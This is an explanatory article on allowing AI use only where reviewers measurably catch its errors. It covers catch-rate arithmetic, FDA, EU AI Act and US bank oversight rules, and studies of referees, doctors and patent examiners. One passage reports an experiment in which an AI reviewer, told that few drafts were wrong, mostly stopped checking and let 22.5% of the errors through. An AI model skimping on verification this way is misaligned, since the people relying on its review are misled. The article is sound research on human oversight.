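# Gating AI deployment on whether reviewers can verify outputs in practice

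## What does it mean to deploy AI only where reviewers can verify its outputs?

Organisations that use AI to draft documents, analyse records or recommend decisions usually have people check the results before anyone acts on them. Deploying AI only where reviewers can verify its outputs is a stricter policy. It allows an organisation to use a system for a task only after showing that reviewers catch the system's errors at the volume and speed of real work. The idea draws on decades of research into how people supervise automated equipment, and on the professional rules that make lawyers or doctors answerable for work they sign.

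Suppose a law firm's AI system drafts 900 contract summaries a week, and a lawyer signs each one before it goes to the client. If one lawyer signs them all in a 40-hour week, each summary gets two minutes and forty seconds. What would show the client that the lawyer had properly checked a signed summary?

Certification on its own shows that someone accepted responsibility, and it may also show that a review took place. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) studied the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI and concluded that certification records the review, but that its effectiveness depends on failure rates nobody has measured. Written policies don't ensure verification either. Williams describes a firm whose lawyer filed fabricated material even though the firm required independent verification of AI output, and cites a database of more than 2,293 such incidents.

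In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, told a New York bankruptcy judge that its emergency motion contained invented citations and misquoted authorities. Its mandatory training had told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The firm said its lawyers had not followed the AI policy, so this was partly a failure of compliance. But the firm also acknowledged, in a letter quoted in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, that its separate process for reviewing citations had missed the errors. Opposing counsel found them. Incidents like this show that reviewers miss errors, but not how often, because nobody counts the filings in which a reviewer caught the mistake.

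### Review, verification and four rates

In a *review*, a person looks at an output and accepts, corrects or rejects it. *Verification* is a check that would reveal an error if there were one. The lawyer reviews 900 summaries, but the firm needs some numbers to find out whether she verifies them.

Suppose it picks one serious kind of error, a summary that misstates or leaves out the client's right to terminate, and suppose that 10% of the drafts contain one. That share, before any review, is the *error rate* (p). The lawyer spots 60% of the bad drafts, which is her *catch rate* (d), and wrongly sends back 10% of the good ones, which is her *false rejection rate* (f). Her week then looks like this:

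| | Draft has the error | Draft is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer accepts | 36 | 729 |
| Lawyer rejects | 54 | 81 |

The client receives the top row: 765 summaries, 36 of them wrong. The *residual error rate* is the share of accepted outputs that still contain an error, here 36/765, or 4.7%. In general:

residual error rate = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

So in this invented week, her review roughly halved the client's risk. If she had signed everything without reading it, the rate would have stayed at 10%, and the paperwork would look the same.

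It matters both how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, since a lawyer who rejected every draft would catch every error but produce nothing. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accordingly treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must pick out evidence of a problem from everything else on the screen. Williams arrives at the same two measures for legal work and finds no body of evidence on either for legal AI.

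The phrase *verifiability threshold* has no settled definition. Here it means the minimum measured performance that reviewers must reach on a task before an organisation may use AI outputs for it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses verifiability differently, to mean the degree to which correctness can be checked automatically, so code with a good test suite scores high and product strategy scores low. A contract summary would score low on that scale even if a firm's lawyers were very good at checking it.

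The threshold applies at a *deployment gate*, the point at which an organisation decides whether to allow, restrict or refuse a system for a stated use. One way to restrict a system is to break the task up and use it only on the parts a reviewer can check. Williams lists this as one choice for a lawyer when verification takes a lot of effort. The lawyer can also redo the work in full, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk.

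### How this differs from other gates

Three more familiar tests can pass a system whose errors the reviewers will miss.

An organisation using a capability threshold decides whether to deploy an AI based on what the system can do. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), experienced professionals compared AI and human work products blind, on tasks from 44 occupations. They rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the human expert's. A firm could reasonably read that as near-expert capability. Yet each comparison took over an hour on average, and two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement was about style and layout, so the figure does not measure missed errors. Still, the capability result gives no reason to think that a reviewer with three minutes could tell a good deliverable from a bad one. An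 AI that summarises contracts as well as a senior associate can easily pass a capability threshold, but when it occasionally omits a termination right, a lawyer who has no time to open the contract will miss the omission.

An accuracy threshold sets how often the system must be right, but Cook (2025) points out in *Automation and Validation* that work which is correct 90% of the time is valuable only if you can identify the other 10%. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured a case close to the contract summaries. Four AI models summarised long financial filings with source citations, and their output was 96.4% accurate. But where the models stated how confident they were, that confidence separated right statements from wrong ones barely better than chance (a score of 0.52, where chance is 0.5). This output would pass a 95% accuracy threshold, but the reviewer would not know which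 statements to check.

Accuracy matters a great deal. Across six kinds of document work, Ahuja found that 57 of 72 set-ups could produce a fully correct answer in a one-off demonstration, but only 32 of those met a stricter standard for production use. Poor accuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 failures. The other three were accurate enough but failed because they gave different answers to the same input. An inaccurate system's outputs can still be verifiable. For example, a sudoku solver that fails half the time is safe to use if someone checks the grid.

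An organisation that requires explanations wants to know how the system reached its answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give an example where this fails. An AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that drove its decision, which praise the special effects and theme. The explanation looks reasonable, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader has to read all of it to find that out. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They tabulated 29 experimental tasks. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the others they did not, and in the remaining three the gain also appeared when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves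 after the results were published, so the clean split deserves some caution. But the mechanism is plausible and would explain why findings in the literature seem to conflict.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, push the argument further and reject explanation as the deciding condition for deployment. A system can be opaque inside and easy to check from outside, or fully transparent and still unfit for the use someone has in mind. (Their own alternative, a six-part profile called Verification Coverage, includes checkability alongside monitoring, appeal and other safeguards.)

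### Why the gate attaches to a task, a reviewer group and a time budget

Konrad and colleagues also hold that a model should be authorised only for a specific use in a particular domain, never in general. In Ahuja's results, one of the four models scored 92.7% across the whole set of tasks but 31.9% on reconciling account balances, so approving that model in general would have approved it for reconciliation too.

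The catch rate also varies with the reviewers and their working conditions, even when the drafts stay the same. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this in a small experiment. An AI model reviewed one-page briefs of company figures, each with one wrong number planted in it, and could look up lines in the original filings. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. In a second test, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer this, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it mostly stopped checking, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. As Lijo says, an AI reviewer following instructions is no evidence of how lawyers behave. But the experiment does show that we can't say how many errors review catches without specifying who is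 reviewing, how much time they have, and what they believe about the drafts.

The time budget needs particular care because skipping the check looks efficient. Lijo imagines two analysts, each given an AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One reads the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. A manager who looks only at speed will prefer the second analyst. If the firm measures its lawyers' catch rate in a quiet afternoon session with twenty minutes per summary, but gives them under three minutes on the job, it has measured a different process from the one it runs.

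Approval still depends on the model. A new version may make different errors, or fewer and subtler ones, so a pass with one version is weak evidence about the next. The approval should therefore name the lawyers, the type of contract, the minutes allowed for each contract, and the version of the system.

### Verifiable in principle, unverified in practice

Everything in a contract summary is verifiable in principle, because a reviewer can compare it with the contract. In practice, the most obvious obstacle is lack of time. The reviewer may also lack expertise. For example, a lawyer who handles property leases may miss an unusual liability cap in a software licence. She may lack access to the sources if an amendment is in a client system that she cannot open. And she may lack the authority to reject the summary, either formally or because a partner has promised delivery by Friday.

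Research on human oversight has produced similar lists of conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that holds that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power covers the authority to reject, and epistemic access covers sources and knowledge. Gaube and colleagues add that relevant cues may be hidden, late or scattered across systems, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. They warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Catalini, Hui and Wu note in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that verification can be technically possible and still cost more than it is worth.

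The kind of error matters as much as the working conditions. Williams separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the draft never mentions. A reviewer can check a citation by looking it up, but nothing in the draft shows that a case is missing, and Williams argues that the only way to find it is to redo the research. This is slightly too pessimistic for contract summaries, since the reviewer has to search only one document, not all of the law. But the lawyer still has to read that document, and can't read forty pages in two minutes and forty seconds.

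### When checking is cheaper than producing

Whether reviewers can keep up depends heavily on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. For some tasks, checking takes far less. Solving an equation may take an hour, while substituting the answer back in takes seconds. Anyone with the source can confirm a quotation. Cook uses the term "certificate" for something that comes with an answer and lets a person confirm it with far less effort than finding it. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. If an AI says that a route exists and draws it, a person can trace the line. This check can only confirm that there is a way out, because a faulty route does not prove that there is none.

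Other tasks have no such shortcut. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing one. A legal judgement, such as whether a court would enforce a penalty clause, is also hard to verify. The reviewer can confirm that the cited cases exist, but to know whether the conclusion is right she has to weigh the authorities herself, which is most of the work of reaching the judgement. A business strategy is even harder to verify, because the evidence arrives years later and luck will have affected the results.

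Long analyses take a lot of work to verify. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) breaks this work into identifying the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering assumptions that the author left unstated, and testing whether the evidence supports the claims. Every new reader has to repeat this work.

GDPval gives a rough estimate of review time for professional work in general. On its published subset of tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do the job and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review a result. The 109 minutes is the time graders took to compare deliverables, so it is only a loose proxy for review time. Lijo concludes from these figures that if an expert reviews every output, even an instant, error-free AI could speed up the job by at most about 3.7 times. Ahuja argues that the ratio of review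 time to working time determines whether using AI is economical, and that field extraction is economical even when a person checks every field, while judgement-heavy work is not.

Faster checking may also improve quality more than a better AI would. In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an existing error and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed error takes up ten hours later. A reviewer who minimises total time, including those later hours, stops searching when the share of drafts with an undetected error falls to 5/(600 − 10), about 0.85%. That stopping point is the same whether the AI started out wrong 5% of the time or 30%. A more accurate AI therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the share of bad drafts the client receives until the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%. Halving the time it takes to find an error halves that share.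 The exact result depends on an idealised search process and on a reviewer who knows the error rate and cares about the time lost later, which may be unrealistic for someone with 900 summaries to sign.

Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance can make a slow check fast. The law firm could require the AI to give the clause number and exact wording behind every date, fee and party name, to let a lawyer confirm these details quickly. But the missing termination right would be just as hard to find. So the firm might let the AI fill in the dates and fees, and have a lawyer read the contract for everything else.

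## Do laws and organisations already apply such a test?

Existing rules partly apply such a test. US and EU regulators have written rules that depend on whether a person can check a system's output, and since 2011 US bank supervisors have advised banks to have independent staff test their models. But neither the rules nor the guidance requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The bank guidance came closest, but the supervisors dropped the relevant passage in April 2026.

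### Clinical software that a doctor can check

The closest legal precedent comes from American medical law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a device. In December 2016 Congress exempted some of this software through the 21st Century Cures Act. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, it explains how it interprets the four criteria for the exemption:

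1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

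The software must meet all four, so verifiability alone isn't enough. Software that interprets a scan remains a device even if a radiologist can look at the same scan and disagree.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell the professional the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. They should also list the medical inputs and the quality those inputs need, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts, including whether any data are missing or corrupted. Developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

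One FDA example of software that passes is a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It names the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match them, and flags missing inputs, so a doctor can open the guideline and confirm the match. An example that fails is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports summary performance figures, but the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developer validated it on independent data, or which variables drove the suggestion. Good performance figures aren't enough for it to pass, because the doctor still can't check the suggestion for a particular patient.

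The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. A program that scans patient records for sepsis and sounds an alarm is therefore a device. The agency also considers how automated the software is, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated answer and to discount or fail to seek evidence against it. The FDA says this bias increases when someone has to act urgently.

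Developers may struggle to predict whether the FDA will consider a decision time-critical. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved the time limit from its discussion of the third criterion to the fourth, but still did not explain when the term applies. An analysis in the National Law Review warns that it could cover many health care settings.

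The guidance also covers urgency but not volume. The lawyer in the previous section had two minutes and forty seconds per summary because there were 900 of them, none of them urgent. A doctor with a long queue of routine recommendations has the same problem. In its examples of software that passes, the FDA assumes that the professional will have enough time and training. It adds that developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases", so a developer can often pass with documents alone, without observing any doctors trying to find a mistake.

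If software fails the test, the FDA regulates it as a device, which can mean that the developer needs clearance or approval before selling it. This is sensible, since somebody else should examine a product that its users can't check. But software that appears reviewable avoids device regulation under the Cures Act, and no one has to show that doctors catch its errors. An organisation with a verifiability threshold would instead demand evidence about its reviewers before it used the system.

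### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. It applies the strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, which Annex III lists, and AI inside products such as toys and medical devices, which fall under Annex I. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

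- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These abilities overlap with the conditions for verification in the previous section, especially knowledge and the authority to reject. But an overseer under Article 14 does not necessarily check each output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes an overseer, who monitors a process and can step in, from a person whose approval every decision requires. Someone who approves every decision without exercising judgement is part of the process but is not overseeing it. On this view, a lawyer who signs 900 unread summaries is not an overseer, while a colleague who monitors the system's results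 and can suspend it might be. The paper concedes that it is hard to say how effective an overseer must be when there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

Article 14 refers to automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. They criticise the provision on three grounds. First, it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and does not regulate the bias itself. Second, it places this duty on providers, although the bias also has causes in the workplace. The organisation that uses the system must appoint competent overseers under a separate article, but the awareness duty does not apply to it. Third, to prove that an overseer deferred too readily, a regulator needs to know what the right decision would have been, which is often impossible. They suggest that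 the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on the bias.

The law firm illustrates the second complaint. The AI vendor can put a warning about over-reliance on every screen, but it can't change how many contracts the firm gives each lawyer, which probably matters more.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring verification of individual outputs in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The second person adds less if both tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 40% of false matches, both miss only 16% when their mistakes are independent, but 40% when the same lookalikes fool both. The article doesn't require anyone to check whether the two make the same mistakes.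 EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to unfinished technical standards, which left companies without an agreed benchmark for compliance. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the market before December 2027 will be exempt unless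 someone substantially modifies them. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

The standards could still make Article 14 more demanding. "Effectively overseen" refers to results, so a standards body could interpret it as requiring evidence that overseers detect errors. It could equally require only a training module and a stop button.

### Effective challenge in US banks

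Banks have used statistical models to price loans and measure risk for decades, and their supervisors have long worried about errors in them. In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the US central bank and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made "effective challenge" the guiding principle. The phrase means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The agencies held that this depends on three things:

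- incentives, which are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers and their pay rewards good criticism
- competence, meaning enough technical knowledge to analyse the model
- influence, meaning the authority and standing to make the bank act.

The guidance, known as SR 11-7, applied the principle through validation. It called for people with no stake in the result to test the model's design, monitor the model in use and compare its outputs with what later happened. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it fixed them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

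This is a true deployment gate, since it can block a model from being used. However, the validators examine the model, while a verifiability threshold would require examining the people who use its outputs every day. The agencies noted that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and that warning applies equally to a lawyer facing a deadline.

One passage did concern users' judgement. The agencies told banks to evaluate why staff override a model and to "track and analyze override performance". If a loan officer makes a loan that the model recommended refusing, the bank can later see whether the borrower repaid, and a few hundred such cases would show whether its officers' judgement improves on the model's. But if the officer refuses a loan that the model recommended, the bank never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. A log of overrides also leaves out the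 bad recommendations that officers accepted, so the bank can't calculate a catch rate from the log alone. The agencies mainly wanted the information as a sign that the model needed work, but they did require banks to look at how well people correct a machine. Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 has an equivalent requirement.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but drops the passage on overrides. It says that validation generally comes before first use, although an urgent business need can justify earlier use with extra controls.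 The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

They also left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should still use its general risk management to choose controls for them, and the OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these systems. For now, a bank that wants to summarise contracts with a language model will find nothing in the guidance about how to check the summaries. The 2011 version probably wouldn't have helped much either, because it defined a model as something that turns data into quantitative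 estimates.

The table compares the three regimes.

| | FDA, fourth criterion | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to check what? | A health professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation | Overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system; two people must verify each remote biometric match | Independent, expert staff must be able to challenge the model's design, data and results |
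| What evidence do regulators want? | Labelling and documents, with usability tests in some cases | A design and measures that enable oversight; technical standards are unfinished | Validation, normally before first use, then monitoring and comparison with real outcomes |
| Does anyone measure reviewer performance? | Not as a rule | The article does not require it | In part under the 2011 version, through overrides; the 2026 version drops this |
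| What happens on failure? | The FDA regulates the software as a device | Once the rules apply, the provider is in breach and can face penalties | The 2011 version told banks to restrict or reject the model; the 2026 version suggests adjusting or redeveloping it |

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a rule requiring review without measuring it can be worse than no rule. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how officials should use algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining what would count as meaningful.

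Green first claims that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He cites both laboratory trials of automation bias and evidence from practice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of their screening tool's errors, but he concludes that the great majority of studies are discouraging.

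He also criticises the idea, found in some European guidance, that people who rarely disagree with an algorithm are not really overseeing it. People can also disagree often without catching many errors. The lawyer in the previous section rejected 135 of her 900 drafts and caught 54 of the 90 bad ones. If she had picked 135 drafts at random, she would have caught about 14. Her override rate would be 15% in both cases, but random rejection would leave 10% of the accepted drafts wrong, the same share as if she had accepted them all.

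Green also claims that ineffective oversight gives flawed systems unearned legitimacy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing defendants. The court knew of concerns about the program's errors and biases, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning undermines itself, because a score that never changes a sentence has no use.

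Oversight also affects who gets the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The vendors blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but Green holds the people who chose such a system more responsible. Something similar could happen at the law firm, where the lawyer's signature makes her answerable for a workload that the partners set.

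The same mechanism applies beyond the policies Green surveyed. The FDA's exemption subjects software to lighter regulation because doctors are supposedly able to check it. If doctors can't do so in practice, the exemption's fourth criterion has removed a safeguard without replacing it.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency should reject the algorithm if this evidence is insufficient or, regardless of oversight, if the algorithm violates fundamental rights or suits the task badly. It would have to publish its justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

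Green's proposal is the closest of the rules and proposals here to a verifiability threshold. The main difference is that he does not say how good the oversight has to be or how an agency should measure it. He also wants democratic approval, which makes sense for bail and welfare decisions but would be excessive for a private firm's contract summaries.

Later research offers several replies, most of them indirect. One concerns Green's definition of oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. His evidence therefore has little bearing on the overseer in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, who watches the whole process and can halt it. A person who can't spot one wrong risk score might still notice that the scores for a whole district have doubled overnight. This is a fair limit on Green's conclusion, but such oversight helps only with errors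 that show up in aggregate.

Another reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says that organisations must set up oversight deliberately and then evaluate it, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* looks for improvements in the user interface. Green accepts that better design could help, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, but he doubts that it can help enough. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask the same people to check the predictions, which Green argues is harder than making them.

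That argument is strong for the cases Green studied, which are largely predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, that a judge can't look up. It is weaker elsewhere, so his pessimism shouldn't carry over automatically to tasks where the answer is in a document. A lawyer can look up a renewal date, even if the AI is better than she is at finding it among forty pages.

The most serious problem with Green's proposal is that some oversight may be impossible to test. Laux and Ruschemeier make this point about proving automation bias, and it applies equally to proving that oversight works. The law firm can plant errors in summaries and count how many its lawyers find, because the summaries can be checked against the contract. A court can't do the same for bail, since nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. Green's rule would then bar the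 algorithm for lack of evidence. That is a drawback, because he acknowledges studies in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants, and the judges who would decide without the algorithm have no measured error rate either.

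## How often do expert reviewers catch errors?

Experts who review work without an AI's answer to guide them catch from about a quarter to nine-tenths of the errors, and much of the difference comes from the task. Journal referees looking for flaws in a medical study catch close to a quarter, while professional transcriptionists correcting a text against a recording catch up to nine-tenths.

### Journal referees

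Some of the best evidence comes from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal that planted errors in papers to test its own referees. In the first experiment, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), written by the journal's editor, reports that the 221 who responded found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee et al., 1998) also reports that neither hiding the authors' names from referees nor making referees sign their reports changed how many errors they noticed.

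Catching two errors out of eight means a 25% chance of catching any given error. The chance of noticing that a paper is faulty also depends on how many errors it contains. A referee with a 25% chance of catching each error would miss all eight only 10% of the time (0.75⁸). The actual share of referees who found nothing was somewhat higher, at 16%, probably because some of them read much less carefully than others. If a paper had only one error, the same referee would miss it 75% of the time. A contract summary whose only flaw is a missing termination right is like the single-error paper.

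*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a later, larger trial in which 607 *BMJ* referees received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the referees found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors, or 29% to 33%. They weren't rushing, since referees spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript without training and 117 minutes with it, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials.

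These rates may understate how many errors referees can find, because a referee who has found two fatal flaws can advise the editor to reject the paper and has little reason to list the other seven. That doesn't explain the errors missed by referees who did not recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues found that these referees spotted fewer errors than those who did. The most commonly detected flaw, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, was identified by over 60% of the referees who recommended rejection and fewer than 40% of the others.

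Schroter and colleagues tried training reviewers through both face-to-face sessions and a self-taught package, with small effects. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may improve error detection slightly.

Giving referees a narrower task looks more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never refereed a clinical trial each used an online tool to assess one manuscript on nine specific points, such as whether the authors had switched the main outcome they were measuring. The novices judged 6.39 of the nine correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process and 4.5 expected from random guessing. These scores aren't catch rates, because they count correct approvals as well as correct objections. The novices had also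 completed a training module, which may explain some of their advantage. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

Referees also miss errors that would take a minute to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an analysis of two 2025 computer science conferences, which found that about one in twenty accepted papers contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Like the invented citations in court filings, this doesn't give a catch rate, but anyone who had looked up those references would have had good reason to object.

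### Code reviewers

Programmers routinely review each other's changes before adding them to a product, and researchers can test how well these reviewers catch errors by giving them code with known faults. One team hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. None found all seven of its known security holes, and developers with more experience did not reliably find more.

Whether reviewers catch an error seems to depend heavily on what they are looking for. In another experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code that didn't properly check user input. Many missed this well-known weakness, but some of them found it when the researchers warned them and asked them to look again. They evidently knew about the weakness but hadn't looked for it. Others missed it even after the warning, unless the code made a familiar kind of attack easy to see.

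Reviewers who know that a test contains errors will do better than they do in their ordinary work. Experimenters who want to measure ordinary review therefore don't tell participants about the errors. In *First Come First Served* (2022), for example, participants reviewed a change to five files without knowing that two of the files each contained a planted bug.

### Doctors signing dictated notes

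Medical notes are closer to the contract summaries, because software writes a draft and a professional signs it. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice software in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reader could easily take this as evidence that doctors catch almost everything.

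The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes by 144 doctors at two American health organisations. A professional transcriptionist edited the software's draft of each note, and then the doctor who had dictated the note checked and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly. In one example, the software turned Rapamune, a transplant drug, into verapamil, a heart drug.

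| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. (Both are net figures, since an editor can also introduce errors.) So most of the drop from 63.6% to 7.8% came from the transcriptionists, who had the recording and whose whole job was to correct the text. The doctors had only their memory of what they'd said, and half of them signed more than 23 hours after the edited note came back. Zhou and colleagues measured that delay but not how long the doctors spent reading.

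Some doctors may not have read the notes at all. Where the recording was unintelligible, the transcriptionist left a row of question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. This is worrying for the law firm, whose lawyer lacks the doctors' advantage of checking their own words.

### What happens when reviewers have less time

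Patent examiners provide an unusually good test of how time pressure affects review. The US Patent Office allots them a set number of hours per application and cuts it by 10% to 15% with most promotions. Between one of the lower pay grades and the top one, the allotment falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2 for simple tools and from 45.1 to 23.4 for AI patents. Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*. They found that as an examiner's hours fell by half, the share of applications she granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points; the overall average was 68%.

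Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with her earlier self, and the patent office generally assigns applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners weren't simply getting better inventions. The most obvious rival explanation is that senior examiners work with less supervision, but grants also rose after the lower promotions, when a senior colleague still had to approve each decision. After promotion, examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and less often rejected applications for obviousness, which takes particularly long to establish. Promotion might still change examiners in other ways, such as by making them more confident.

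Frakes and Wasserman couldn't measure how often patent examiners catch errors, because no definitive record shows which patents should have been granted. They looked instead at inventions whose owners also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. After US examiners were given less time, the inventions they approved were less likely to be approved by the other two offices. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, the results of later US challenges are consistent with this finding. Jotwell also reports Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that more thorough examination would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in application and litigation costs.

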